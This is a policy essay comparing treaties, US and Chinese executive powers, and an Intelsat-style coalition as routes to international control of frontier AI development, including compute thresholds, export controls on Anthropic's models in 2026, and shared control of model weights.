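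The Kyoto Protocol on climate change set a threshold for ratification instead of listing the states that had to ratify. It needed 55 states, including industrialised ones responsible for at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. If an AI treaty copied the second condition but counted notable models instead of emissions, it could not enter into force without the United States, which produced 50 of the 95 models in Stanford HAI's figures for 2025, but it could without China, which produced 30. China might therefore prefer a simpler rule that the treaty binds nobody until both countries ratify it.

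### How the United States and China would join

A US president needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present to ratify a treaty. If all 100 vote, 34 can block it. Consent would be hard to win for any agreement that restricts a major American industry, and harder still for one that gives China an equal say.

Congress can also approve an international agreement by ordinary law, which takes a majority in both houses and the president's signature. The United States joined the International Labour Organization this way. The organisation's original constitution was part of the Treaty of Versailles, which the Senate rejected. In 1934 Congress passed a joint resolution, which has the force of a statute, authorising the president to accept membership. It did the same for the World Health Organization in 1948. In 1945 Congress passed a law that approved membership of the International Monetary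 Fund and the World Bank and provided for the American financial contribution.

None of those organisations could order an American company to stop making its main product. A closer precedent is the 1972 interim agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of their missile launchers for five years. Congress approved it by joint resolution, so ordinary legislation has supported a limit on strategic technology at least once. Later presidents sent the main nuclear arms treaties to the Senate, and senators would probably insist on the same for a treaty on superintelligence.

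Ordinary legislation has a practical advantage over the treaty procedure, because an agency treaty would almost certainly need domestic legislation anyway. One statute could approve the agreement, prohibit the training runs and fund the American share. Under the treaty procedure, the president would need 67 senators for the treaty and then majorities in both houses for the legislation. The advantage is limited because a minority in the Senate can usually delay a bill until the majority finds 60 votes. A president might also try to conclude an executive agreement alone, but its legal basis would be much weaker.

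In China, the constitution gives the decision to ratify a treaty to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, a body of about 170 members that meets roughly every two months. It ratified the WAICO agreement at the closing meeting where it also passed a revised Water Law and a law on activities in Antarctica, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). The committee rarely refuses what the leadership proposes, so the hard part comes before signature, when the Communist Party's leaders decide what they want.

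This makes Chinese ratification quicker to obtain, but the WAICO vote is weak evidence about a stricter treaty. China had proposed WAICO and would host it, and the organisation will not restrict Chinese developers. Admitting foreign inspectors to Alibaba's data centres would be a very different decision. China would also have reason to doubt an American signature, since the president cannot promise the Senate's vote. The two governments could deal with this by exchanging ratifications on the same day.

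### A treaty that halts development

The draft by Scher and colleagues includes the kind of limits WAICO lacks. It would stop the development of more capable general AI, possibly for decades, while letting people keep using existing models. It does not pool development in a common laboratory. It describes how states could enforce the moratorium that an exclusive developer would need, whether or not they also create one.

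The draft sets two compute thresholds in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model:

| Computation used in training | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval in advance, and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |

The upper threshold is so low that the treaty would forbid developers to train new models on the scale of ones that were already public in 2025. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train R1 and that OpenAI used about 5 × 10²⁴ to train gpt-oss-120B, both of which anyone can download. Scher and colleagues defend the low threshold as caution, because nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous model and setting the threshold too high could be a fatal mistake.

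To enforce the thresholds, governments would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory, and check what their owners use them for. The draft would allow no more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At first, inspectors would need continuous physical access to the larger sites. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips might let them detect whether a computer was training a model or running one.

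An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision developers commonly use for training, and perhaps half that in practice. A cluster at the limit of 16 H100s would therefore take about four years to reach the upper threshold, so a small hidden cluster is not a promising way to break the ban. But it would reach the lower threshold in about two weeks. A group could use a legal, unmonitored cluster for training that requires approval, and inspectors of large data centres would not see it.

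Better algorithms make this worse every year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run at the lower threshold would match one at the upper threshold after a little over four years. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues also cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone reduced the computation needed about sevenfold.

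This is why the draft restricts research as well as chips. In its most controversial part, parties would prohibit work that advances general AI or helps developers evade verification, but would still allow narrow applications such as self-driving cars. Inspectors would check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, and governments would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

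Counting people may not be enough. The draft's measures concentrate on training, but it acknowledges that governments will also have to control how people use models if developers train one that can automate much of AI research. Models already write a large share of the code at AI companies, so a treaty negotiated now would probably need controls on use from the beginning, and these would reach much further into ordinary business.

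An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members and room for a few other powers later. Other states would join the treaty without an equal say in running it. Scher and colleagues want few decision-makers so that the rules can change quickly, and they think the two leading powers could get nearly every other country to join by offering benefits and, where necessary, imposing sanctions. Guterres, by contrast, wants a seat for every nation. A country like Kenya, which has a vote in WAICO, would accept limits that two other governments could revise.

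Parties could adopt the agreement in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and moving on to the full restrictions as political support grew. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this support did not exist in 2025, that the agreement would give up the American lead, and that inspections could leak secrets. The staged approach makes it easier for parties to sign, but the early stages wouldn't stop anyone from training a dangerous model.

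Scher and colleagues list possible conditions for lifting the halt, including reliable methods for aligning superintelligence and a globally monitored development project that proceeds cautiously. Their treaty could therefore lead to a global AI development agency, long after the ban begins. A treaty can also create a joint developer directly, as William MacAskill's draft for a coalition of states would.

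### A framework convention first

Governments that are not ready for limits like these can still begin with a treaty. Singapore has suggested a framework convention under the United Nations that would set out principles and institutions, leaving detailed duties to later protocols. In August 2026, Magliveras wrote that nobody at the UN was discussing a treaty to regulate AI. The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models followed on 21 September, but it is not a treaty and is not binding.

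The main advantage of a framework treaty is that more states are willing to join. A state can accept that AI should remain under human control, and agree to meet every year, without knowing what this will eventually cost its companies. The United States, then the largest emitter, joined the UN's framework convention on climate change in 1992 with the Senate's consent. But it never ratified the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, which contained the most important part, binding targets for rich countries.

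Protection of the ozone layer went much better. The Vienna Convention of 1985 mainly committed its parties to cooperate and share research. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 set a timetable for cutting ozone-destroying chemicals, and every UN member has since joined it. A few companies made most of those chemicals, just as a few companies build most frontier AI. But the chemical companies could develop substitutes and sell them to the same customers. An AI company that had to stop training stronger models would have no obvious substitute to sell, so its government would probably resist a strict protocol for longer.

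A framework convention on AI already exists, and it shows how much content negotiators may give up. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened it for signature in September 2024. The Council's members negotiated it with several other countries, including the United States, Canada and Japan. According to the entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* in Verdragenbank, the Dutch treaty register, the EU ratified it on 15 May 2026, while Canada, Japan and Israel had signed but not ratified it.

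The *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (Council of the European Union, 2024) concerns the effects of AI on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It lets governments choose how to address the risks from private companies and does not require them to apply it to national security. It also generally excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use. It would therefore mostly not cover a laboratory training the world's most capable model until the model was released, which is too late by Hausenloy and colleagues' reasoning.

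Postponing the hard questions can also delay the rest of a treaty. Negotiators of the Pandemic Agreement left the sharing of dangerous pathogens, and of vaccines developed from them, to a separate annex. According to ASIL Insights, the agreement can enter into force only after the annex is adopted and 60 states have ratified. An AI framework convention should probably not make its entry into force depend on unresolved issues, so that its institutions can start work while states are still negotiating compute thresholds.

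A framework can usefully settle early how later rules will change. Under the Montreal Protocol, the parties can speed up the cuts for a chemical it already covers. They try for consensus, but a two-thirds vote is enough if it includes majorities of both the richer and the poorer countries. The new timetable binds every party, even those that voted against it, without another round of ratification. The same procedure would let an AI agency lower its compute threshold every year as algorithms improved, which would remove one of the main advantages of a voluntary agreement over a treaty. But the United States and China would be agreeing in advance to limits that other countries could tighten, and each would probably demand a veto first.

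## The case for a national executive order

A treaty that lets other countries tighten the limits on American and Chinese companies could take years to negotiate, if the two governments accept it at all. The government that hosts the leading companies can restrict them within days. For frontier AI, that is mostly the US government, since OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are all American. On a Friday afternoon in June 2026, officials in Washington sent one of these companies a letter, and by that night nobody in the world could use its two best models.

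A US president could also offer advanced chips and AI models to governments that accept common rules and refuse them to the rest. American companies design most advanced AI chips, and US export rules cover some chips that foreign factories make with American technology, including those that TSMC makes in Taiwan for Nvidia. Customers abroad use American models over the internet and would lose them if Washington cut off access. A new international agency would have to ask its members for chips, and it would start with nothing to withhold from a state that refused to join.

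An order could also come first without ruling out a treaty. The plan for MAGIC, the proposed exclusive developer, begins with moratoriums in the United States and a few other countries. If a president could impose the American moratorium by order, other governments would not have to wonder whether the Senate would approve it.

### The June 2026 order and the controls on Anthropic

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026, about two months after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. The order gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for reviewing new models. The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access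 to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom they could choose together with officials. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licences for developing or releasing models.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a voluntary scheme does not cover developers that decline to take part. The order also provided no new money. The Treasury was supposed to set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities within 30 days, but had not specifically asked Congress to fund one for 2027.

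HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) reports that Anthropic had taken part, giving the government a preview of its new model and working with officials to reduce the risks. On 9 June the company released the model in two versions. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

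The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. Anthropic now needed a licence before it could give any foreign person access to either version, including its own foreign employees in California. The company had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign, so it switched both versions off for everyone.

The two sides disagree about whether this was necessary. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official complained that Anthropic's response to the flaw had damaged the government's trust. Trump's adviser David Sacks said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that it refused. Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the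 same vulnerabilities. The Commerce Department did not have to prove its case to anyone before the letter took effect.

On 26 June the department let certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then the company had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. It had also promised the government earlier access to future models and a large amount of computing power for testing.

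OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 at the time. At the government's request, it released the model first to a small group of partners on 26 June, and Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a wide release. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these steps together amount to a licensing system, because every developer now knows what may happen if it turns down a "voluntary" request. The Center often criticizes Trump, but the Foundation for American Innovation, which is much friendlier to the technology industry, reached the same conclusion in June in *What Should Be Done* (2026). Both are guessing at OpenAI's motives, and OpenAI called the limited release a short-term step towards a repeatable process. Still, OpenAI had an obvious reason to cooperate, having just seen a competitor lose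 its best product overnight.

The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) wrote in October that outsiders still did not know which models it covered, who could read it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters for a global agency because, if the framework forbids sharing, an American company that follows it cannot let an international body test its models.

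The June episode is a weaker precedent for controlling AI development than it appears. An exclusive developer would need members to stop training runs, but the US government did not try to stop one, and its letter did not forbid Anthropic to train a stronger model. The company could also have kept serving Americans if it had been able to identify them, and next time it may have a system for checking nationality.

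### Export control law

The Commerce Department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Export controls can cover services, technology and information as well as goods (Cremean, 2026). The department can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately, without the usual public consultation. Officials had used such letters fairly often to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* therefore says the tool is not new, but calls the breadth of this order unprecedented.

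Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter: a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and a rule against exports that might help military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Neither fits very well. The rule applies to particular countries, yet the letter also covered users in Canada and France.

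It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet is an export. If a company "releases" controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. But someone who types a question into Fable 5 receives an answer without seeing the weights or the source code. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the Commerce Department advised companies that remote use of software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that the department did not already have that power.

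The government's best reply is probably that a competitor can copy much of what a model does through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* counters that engineers can also work backwards from a finished program to something like its source code, yet the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner the finished program as a release.

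Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic to the government and finds its legal framework at least plausible on its face. Some of a model's answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might themselves count as controlled technology. The weights are an even clearer example of such technology, but they stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model. A control on weights would therefore mainly affect the company's foreign employees, and could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw.

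On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued over the controls. The government lifted them a week later, so a court may never decide whether they were lawful, even though they set a precedent for later presidents.

Even if the courts accepted the government's reading, export law would be most useful for keeping chips, weights and perhaps model access from other countries. It gives the president no obvious power to stop an American company from training a model for American customers. An order also cannot recall a model that anyone can already download. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work after a model is published, but only at the right chokepoints.

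### Emergency economic powers

After declaring an emergency over a foreign threat, a president can use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 to block or regulate transactions in which a foreign country or person has an interest. Presidents use the act mostly for sanctions. The Treasury has used it to ban the supply of certain cloud services to Russia, and a president could probably cut off a foreign AI laboratory in the same way.

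IEEPA is a poor basis for governing AI at home. Many training runs involve no foreign party, although a lawyer might argue that foreign investors or imported chips provide a foreign link. The Act also forbids controls on "informational materials", such as books and films. Legion argues in its lawsuit that this protection covers Fable 5, and no court has settled the question.

The Supreme Court recently limited the president's powers under IEEPA. The Act allows the president to "regulate" imports, and the Trump administration thought this included imposing tariffs. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), decided on 20 February, the Court held that it did not, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) reports. The decision did not affect ordinary sanctions, but a president who relied on a similarly general word to shut down an industry would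 probably have trouble defending the order in court.

Under the major questions doctrine, courts want clear language from Congress before they read a vast power into a statute. An article in War on the Rocks warns that if courts apply the doctrine to AI, only clear authorisation from Congress will hold up in court. It proposes a review agency, created by statute, that would have to justify every restriction with independently validated findings.

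### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act is the most promising of the three statutes for a president who wants to build AI, because Congress wrote it to direct industry. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that Title I lets the president require companies to accept federal contracts and give them priority. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, separates two powers in this title. The government regularly uses the first to have its orders filled first. The second, which it has barely used since the Korean War, lets it force a company to take on new work, or "allocate materials, services, and facilities" as the president thinks necessary for national defence.

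Read literally, that phrase could let a president allocate chips and data centres to a national AI project. In February 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Rozenshtein thinks the government would have a reasonable case if it only wanted the existing model on different terms. Making Anthropic retrain the model would be harder to defend, because that looks like ordering a product the company does not make.

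By the same reasoning, a president would struggle to make Anthropic hand its weights to an international agency. The company sells access to its models but not the weights. Under current regulations, a company can normally reject an order for something it does not supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. The Act is also an odd basis for a moratorium, since its purpose is to increase production.

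Title VII may prove more useful than the dramatic powers in Title I. President Biden used Title VII in 2023 to make AI companies report their training activities and safety test results, and a licensing body would need this kind of information. CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* (2026) describes an October plan to spend money under the Act on fuel production, so at least part of the Act seems to have outlasted its September expiry date.

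### Seizing a company and paying for it

A president who could not get what they needed from these statutes might be tempted to take over the companies. In April 1952, during the Korean War, Harry Truman ordered the Secretary of Commerce to seize and run most of the country's steel mills because the steelworkers' union was about to strike. The steel companies sued, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown*.

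Truman argued, correctly, that the army needed steel. The Court ruled that no statute authorised the seizure, and that Congress had considered such a power for labour disputes in 1947 and rejected it. In a concurring opinion that courts still use, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, weakest when Congress opposes it, and more dependent on circumstances when Congress has been silent. A president's power to seize OpenAI by executive order would probably be at or near its weakest.

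The law has since become less favourable to a seizure. In 1952 the Defense Production Act still contained a limited power to requisition property, which Truman's government did not use to seize the mills. Nicastro (2024) testified to a House committee that the title containing this power lapsed on 30 June 1953. Three other titles, including those on wages, prices and labour disputes, lapsed in the same year.

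If Congress did authorise a takeover, the government would have to pay. The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use, and courts usually measure this by market value. In 1984 the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property for this purpose, so model weights probably are too. Anthropic and OpenAI alone would cost $3 trillion or more, nearly half of what the federal government spends in a year.

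The halfway version of the plan, in which developers must stop frontier training but keep their models, may cost the government much less than having an agency acquire everything. During the Second World War, the government ordered gold mines to close so that their workers and equipment could go to mines producing more useful metals. The owners demanded compensation, but the Supreme Court refused it in 1958 because the government had never taken possession of the mines. A moratorium on frontier training could follow that example, although its legal case would be weaker if it had no statute behind it and no war to justify it.

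Congress also controls the money. Under the Constitution nobody can spend from the Treasury without an appropriation, and the June order was subject to one. A president can still start something with funds that an existing department already has. In November 2025 Trump used an order to launch the Genesis Mission, in which the Department of Energy is to build a shared AI platform for science from its laboratories' computers and data. That is a national AI project, but one at the frontier would need many billions of dollars more. Franklin Roosevelt's administration hid about $2 billion for the atomic bomb in the army's budget, with the help of a few congressional leaders. Today it would be hard to hide a frontier project's data centres or their electricity bills.

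### What a president can agree with other countries

An executive order cannot create an international organisation, because foreign governments cannot become parties to it. If a president ordered the Department of Energy to build a global AI development agency and invite scientists from forty countries, the agency would still be part of the US government. Its foreign partners would have no right under international law to vote on its decisions, see its results or remain involved.

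A president can come closer by signing an executive agreement, which can help found an international body, at least if the other country signs too. In January 1981 the United States and Iran settled the hostage crisis through the Algiers Accords, which created a tribunal in The Hague to decide claims between them. Congress did not vote on the accords. When an American company objected that it had lost its right to sue Iran in U.S. courts, the Supreme Court sided with the president. Intelsat also began with an executive agreement, in 1964.

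The tribunal is an encouraging but fairly narrow precedent. The Court relied partly on IEEPA and partly on a long history of presidents settling claims without objection from Congress. Presidents have no comparable history of closing American laboratories. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Court refused to let President George W. Bush turn an international obligation into domestic law by memorandum. A president who promised other governments that American companies would stop training large models might still need Congress to make the companies comply.

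The Quebec Agreement of 1943 is a closer precedent for an agency that develops dangerous technology. Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed in secret to pool American and British work on the atomic bomb, under a committee that also included Canada. British scientists moved to Los Alamos, and the arrangement worked well during the war. But almost nobody in Congress knew about it, and in 1946 Congress banned the sharing of atomic secrets. Britain had to build its own bomb. A country that sent its best AI researchers to a joint American project would risk being cut off in the same way if its only guarantee was the president's agreement.

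It is now harder for presidents to legally hide international agreements from Congress. Under the Case–Zablocki Act of 1972, the State Department must report these agreements to Congress. Since 2023 it has had to report them monthly and explain the legal authority for each one. Congress has no vote under this procedure, but members who dislike an agreement can refuse to fund it.

An executive order becomes useful again once an international agency exists. Under the International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945, the president can protect an organisation's property and archives in the United States by naming it in an order. The country must already take part in the organisation through a treaty, or under an Act of Congress that authorises or funds its participation. If a president joined an agency without Congress, the agency would not qualify until Congress at least funded US participation.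 The protection is also incomplete. In 2019 the Supreme Court decided that these organisations generally have the same immunity as foreign governments, which people can sue over commercial activities. An agency that sold access to its models might therefore face frequent lawsuits in American courts.

### An initiative that others join

A president can also invite other governments to cooperate without founding an organisation. In December 2002 Spanish forces boarded a ship carrying North Korean missiles to Yemen, but the United States let it go because no law allowed anyone to keep the cargo. The following May, President Bush proposed the Proliferation Security Initiative, through which countries would help one another intercept shipments of weapons of mass destruction. Eleven countries published its principles in September 2003, and more than 100 states now support them.

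The initiative has no treaty, secretariat or budget. Each country acts under its own laws and decides case by case whether to help. The United States then added binding agreements with Panama, Liberia and other countries where many shipowners register their vessels. These agreements set out how American crews could ask to board those vessels.

China has never joined the initiative, whose record is difficult to judge. In October 2003 Germany and Italy diverted a ship carrying uranium centrifuge parts to Libya. American officials presented this as a success for the initiative, but a State Department official of the time later described it as a separate operation.

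A similar initiative for AI could start with chips. Participating governments might search for smuggled processors, report unusually large purchases and tell one another about previously unknown data centres. They could do this within months, mostly under existing laws. Such an initiative could help enforce a moratorium, but its members could not use it to build a model together, because no institution would exist to own the computers or decide what to train on them.

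### What China's government could order

China's leaders face fewer legal obstacles at home. In July 2021 the Communist Party and the government issued a joint directive banning for-profit tutoring of children in core school subjects. It destroyed most of a very large industry within months, and no court could set it aside. An AI company in Hangzhou would have little hope of resisting a similar directive.

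China also has a more formal kind of licensing than the United States. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public have generally had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms if the service could influence public opinion. The rules do not cover research that a company keeps to itself, so, like the American controls in June, they do not stop anyone from training a model.

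Beijing has a different kind of influence abroad. It has used export controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for many electronic products, but it cannot cut other countries off from the leading AI chips because its own companies struggle to get them. Several leading Chinese developers also publish their models' weights, which no government can take back. An order from Beijing has no more force in the United States than an American order has in China, and China still needed a treaty to found WAICO.

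### The Trump–Xi understanding

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). In the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

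This is an understanding between two leaders, with no published text that could be called a treaty. Spoken promises can bind states under international law, but only if the leaders meant them to, and neither government has claimed that they did. If the American side considered the understanding binding, the Case–Zablocki Act would require officials to put it in writing for Congress.

Two leaders can sometimes achieve a good deal by giving parallel orders at home. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from abroad and from its ships. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar Soviet cuts eight days later. They signed no treaty, and thousands of warheads left service much faster than negotiators could have managed. Trump and Xi could each order a pause in the largest training runs, if their domestic powers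 allowed it, and let them resume if the other did not follow. But the 1991 promises included no inspections, so when American officials later accused Russia of not keeping all of its promises, there was no agreed way to find out who was right.

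## The case for starting with a small coalition, as Intelsat did

A country could use several of these instruments in turn, first passing a national law, then making a provisional agreement with a few partners, and leaving the permanent treaty until the project was running. The United States and its allies followed this order to build the first global network of communications satellites. They founded Intelsat, the organisation that owned the network, in August 1964, and its first satellite was in orbit the following April. The treaty with its permanent rules didn't take effect until 1973. Some supporters of an international AI project want it to begin the same way, because a few countries could start work before they agreed on how to run it in the long term.

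### How the United States founded Intelsat

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) traces Intelsat to May 1961, when President Kennedy promised Congress a moon landing and a global satellite system. The Soviet Union had put the first person into space six weeks earlier. AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, was already planning its own satellites and could probably have connected the United States with Europe sooner. But Kennedy's administration also wanted to reach developing countries, partly to win them over in the Cold War, and AT&T had little commercial reason to serve them.

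Congress passed the Communications Satellite Act in August 1962. The Act created a private company, Comsat, to set up the system with other countries. Telecommunications carriers owned half of Comsat and the public owned the other half, while the president appointed three of its fifteen directors. *The Legal Commitment of the United States to the INTELSAT System* (Rein and Frank, 1989) explains that the Act also stopped American regulators from licensing a rival international system unless the government had unique needs or the national interest required it. Because Congress had authorised the project in advance, the executive agreements that followed had the same force in American law as a treaty.

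American negotiators kept the United Nations and developing countries out of the talks, expecting them to demand one vote per country. The Europeans negotiated as a bloc, and the United States insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight. The interim agreement needed only two governments to take effect, and it took effect on 20 August 1964, the day it opened for signature. Satellite Today's *SSPI Timeline* (2010) counts 15 signatories that day, 11 of them bound at once. They were mostly Western European countries, plus the United States, Canada, Japan and the Vatican. By 1973 Intelsat had more than 80 members, according to SNAC's *International Telecommunications Satellite Consortium*.

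| Stage | US share of votes | Who managed the satellites |
|---|---|---|
| Communications Satellite Act, 1962 | No international body yet | Comsat, under US law |
| Interim agreement, 1964 | About 60%, and never below 50.5% | Comsat, on the members' behalf |
| Definitive treaty, signed in 1971, in force from 1973 | At most 40% | Comsat until 1979, then Intelsat itself |

The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) matched each member's votes to its share of the costs, which the negotiators based on expected telephone traffic. Members tried to agree unanimously and otherwise decided by majority, so the United States could have settled ordinary questions alone. Fourteen kinds of decision, including the type of satellite and the budget, needed 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member's votes. If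 members were still deadlocked after 60 days, 8.5 points were enough for some of these. Canada, Japan and Australia together had 8.5 points, so with their support the United States could then pass those decisions even if all of Europe opposed them. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

### What the partners gained by accepting interim terms

European governments had considered threatening to build their own system, but they lacked the technology. Under the interim agreement they got satellite service, a return on their investment and the right to own ground stations. They could use inventions from the joint work without paying royalties. Their companies could also expect contracts roughly in proportion to their country's share, provided their bids were as good as competing ones.

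The Europeans also got a promise that the United States would call a conference on permanent rules. Those rules had to let every member of the International Telecommunication Union join, protect existing investments and give all parties a say in general policy. Everyone expected the American lead to shrink, so the Europeans had reason to expect a better deal later. The United States controlled the early decisions it cared about most, above all the choice of geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the Earth and could serve poor countries with simpler ground stations.

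The members aimed for basic global coverage in late 1967 but didn't reach it until 1969. They wanted the permanent rules in force by January 1970, but these took effect more than three years late. The interim agreement stayed in force until then, so the delay prolonged the United States' majority.

The United States gave up that majority under the 1971 treaty, the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)*, which capped each member of the Board of Governors at 40% of the votes. A substantive decision could pass with the support of either at least four governors who together held two-thirds of the votes, or all but three governors, whatever their share of the votes. The second route meant that the United States could no longer veto a decision alone.

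### An Intelsat for AGI

In a note that Forethought published in January 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill draws on this history to propose an "Intelsat for AGI". He defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. His nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the chip industry. Other countries and very large companies could join later.

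MacAskill leaves Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, off the list of founders to make China more likely to join. He also leaves China off the list, because he presumes the United States would refuse to have it as a founder. Both could become ordinary members.

The United States would own 52% of the project, and the other eight founders would own 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries "in good standing", meaning those that haven't trained models above the project's compute threshold without permission or attacked its members, for example by hacking. The project would sell the remaining 23% in stages to new members. Companies could buy shares and receive profits, but only countries could vote.

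Founders would pay in proportion to their shares. MacAskill thinks that on current trends the largest training run could cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. At that price, the United States would owe $520 billion and the other eight founders about $19 billion each on average. In return, those eight would get a say in a technology they could not afford to develop alone.

The project would hire one or more companies, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, to do the development, and would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. Members would stop frontier training outside the project. The plan's draft treaty is slightly looser. It lets members train above 10²⁷ FLOP if the project approves and inspectors can check that the model isn't gaining the ability to automate AI research. That threshold, which the project could change as algorithms improved,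 is a thousand times higher than the one above which Scher and colleagues would prohibit training.

Non-members in good standing would get cheap, restricted access to the project's models and could trade in AI products. Members would also promise not to use AI to violate these countries' sovereignty. Countries not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade with members.

Like the first Intelsat agreement, the draft treaty is provisional. Members would have to replace it within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

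### When the United States could decide alone

Suppose the project has a new model and the United States wants to release it, but every other member wants more testing. Deployment is a major decision under MacAskill's rules, so it needs two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. The United States has 52% of the votes and would be the only founder in favour, so the project would not release the model.

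If five other founders change their minds, the United States meets the second condition but perhaps not the first. The other eight founders average just under 1.9% each, so the six supporters have about 61% and still need more than 5 percentage points from other members. All nine founders together have 67%, barely above two-thirds. Any four founders can block a release, and so can the United States alone, because everyone else together has only 48%.

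This calculation counts every share as a vote, but companies' shares carry none, and MacAskill does not explain how to treat them. If companies bought the whole 23% and the project counted only the remaining shares, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, enough to reach two-thirds by itself. The six-founder rule would still prevent it from acting alone, but the draft treaty leaves that rule out and requires only two-thirds of the votes, so the United States could release the model or amend the treaty by itself.

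If the disagreement were about starting a larger training run, a simple majority would probably be enough, because this isn't on MacAskill's list of major decisions. The United States could then go ahead over every other member's objections. But the safety policy that all development has to follow would need two-thirds of the votes, and the partners could try to write limits on training into it. They would have good reason to insist on those limits before joining, because a vote on release could come too late.

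### Divided weights and shared switches

A government that hosts the computers might ignore a vote it has lost. To guard against this, MacAskill proposes putting half of the project's computing power in the United States and half in other founding countries, with shutdown switches that the leaders of every founding country could use. He also proposes encrypting the model weights and dividing them among the founders, so that nobody could decrypt them unless six founders agreed.

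Shamir's secret sharing makes this division possible. A computer hides the decryption key in a random polynomial of degree five and gives each founder one point on the curve. Any six founders can combine their points to work out the polynomial and recover the key. Five founders who pooled their points would learn nothing about the key, because every possible key would remain equally likely.

This protects stored weights very well, but a computer normally has to decrypt a model to run it. If a model the founders had approved were running in Texas, American officials might be able to copy its weights. Other founders could switch off the data centre, but the copy would survive. Special hardware might reduce this risk, though the American government would control the building.

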